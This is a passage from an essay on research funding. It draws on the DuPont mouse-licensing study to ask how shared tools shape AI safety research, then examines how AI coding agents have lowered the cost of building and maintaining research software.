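Research on laboratory mice suggests the opposite. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and put strict conditions on academics who wanted to use them. In 1998 and 1999 it reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed most of the conditions. Instead of buying a costly licence and reporting to DuPont every year, scientists now filled in a one-page form and paid a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do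 intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared research before and after the agreements. Scientists who use an engineered mouse usually cite the paper that introduced it, so the team counted citations to 130 papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice. As a comparison, they used about 2,000 papers on mice that the agreements didn't cover. Most of those were "knock-out" mice, a product of the kind of gene targeting that reviewers had once told Mario Capecchi to drop. These are the estimated effects:

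| Citations to the affected mice | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| From senior authors who hadn't cited that mouse before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +13%, not statistically significant |
| Keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already in use | −7.5%, not statistically significant |

So easier access brought in new people, who took the research in new directions. Murray and colleagues added in their published 2016 version that the agreements didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

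The effect depended on what researchers had lacked before. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain, and citations to them in basic research journals rose by 120%. Scientists could already get Onco mice but faced legal risks if they moved towards practical applications. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57% in applied journals and hardly changed in basic ones. The Cre-lox estimate comes from only 28 mice, so its size is uncertain.

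The study doesn't show where the newcomers came from. The affected mice received roughly 1,700 citations a year, so a 30% rise is about 500. The comparison mice received around 41,000. If all 500 had been diverted from the comparison mice, their total would have fallen by only about 1%, too little to notice. Murray and colleagues show that a cheaper tool can make the research around it more varied, but the field as a whole might have gained much less than 30%.

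### Which pattern AI safety is likely to follow

The two studies are compatible because the streetlight study examines the effect of learning that a particular project is fairly good, while the mouse study examines the effect of lowering the cost of an instrument that many projects can use. NDIF, Inspect and TransformerLens are mostly instruments, so the mouse study is the closer match, especially where researchers previously had no access to large models. Another library for small models that people can already study would probably have a much weaker effect.

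A promising result from such a tool can discourage teams from taking risks to find something better. Sparse autoencoders looked good enough to follow in 2023 and 2024, and their results were public, so each team could leave riskier searches to others. If a much better approach to interpretability existed, the concentration of work on sparse autoencoders may have delayed its discovery. This concern is about lost variety within interpretability, which is different from the complaint that interpretability took people from agent foundations.

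Interpretability has become a busy field, which may have offered some protection. In both studies by Hoelzemann and colleagues, the effect faded when many people competed for the same rewards. Small fields could be more vulnerable. A few dozen theorists who all pursue one half-promising definition of agency could miss a better one, even if no funder has paid for a tool.

Murray and colleagues argue that open access leads to new kinds of research because academics can choose their own questions. A researcher whose grant specifies three papers on feature dictionaries can't easily use the same software to study something else. Funders who want the benefits found in the mouse study may therefore have to combine shared tools with grants that let researchers choose their questions.

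Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend that funders pay for "floodlights", broad maps such as the Human Genome Project, so that one early lead doesn't stand out merely because it is visible. Gemma Scope is partly a floodlight, since it covers every layer of two models, but it covers only one method. A floodlight for AI safety as a whole might be a set of small pilots across all the agendas, with failures published as prominently as successes.

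Neither study examines money that funders move between budgets. If Coefficient Giving paid Epoch AI's $68 million out of a fixed safety budget, that left $68 million less for other projects, even if no researcher changed subject.

### When software becomes cheap

The price of building software has fallen sharply since funders made many of these grants. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub used AI agents to rewrite the program behind its Copilot agent in another programming language, Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines. The work took about three and a half months and required about three weeks of the lead engineer's time. The AI use cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. Stephen Toub, the lead engineer, estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. He writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026)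 that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

People still had plenty to do in GitHub's rewrite. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team made the change in 128 steps, with automated tests and human review. Another team moved the 535,000 lines of a program called Bun to a new language in only 11 days.

AI agents are well suited to rewriting software because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex warns that agents still miss hidden behaviour in the old system, and that new software is harder because developers can't always say in advance what a correct result would be. Building an interpretability library that must match an existing one's answers for 50 models is close to a rewrite, while building ARIA's Arena for AI agents is closer to designing something new.

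This changes the costs behind the original complaint, because the features that make a software project easy for a funder to check, such as a complete specification and automatic tests, also make it easy for an AI agent to build. Suppose hiring two engineers to build the library imagined at the beginning would have cost $400,000, and agents cut that to $100,000, including supervision. The $300,000 saved would pay for 25,000 hours of non-specialist judging at $12 an hour, or about 3,500 hours of expert time at $85.

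A funder who kept paying the old price for software libraries would be wasting money, even if funding them was the right choice in 2023. Some useful tools may no longer need a grant, because researchers can build them during ordinary projects. That could also add to the glut of overlapping tools.

Agents can do part of the upkeep. Turner (2026) notes in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* that academic software often loses its maintainer when a postdoctoral researcher leaves. Turner describes an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code that extracts testable rules from an old program's behaviour, rewrites the program and compares the two versions on identical inputs. It also plants errors to see whether the tests catch them. A tool like this could have made it much easier to add new models to TransformerLens.

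Other parts of upkeep depend on knowledge that isn't in the code. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, explains that old software accumulates constraints recorded outside it, including the expectations of other teams. An unsupervised agent may write code that seems to work but has the wrong design. For a research library, those expectations might include a number format that dozens of unpublished experiments rely on. Someone has to know the users, decide which old behaviour to preserve and warn people when a result has changed, so paying a maintainer may be a better use of funds than paying for another library.

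Specifications have become more valuable for the same reason. Once an agent can build a multi-agent simulator in a few weeks, most of the remaining work is deciding what it should simulate and how to score it. AI reduces the cost of human studies less. It can build the website where people judge answers, and perhaps help screen out scammers, but researchers studying whether people can spot an AI's mistakes still have to pay participants for every hour.
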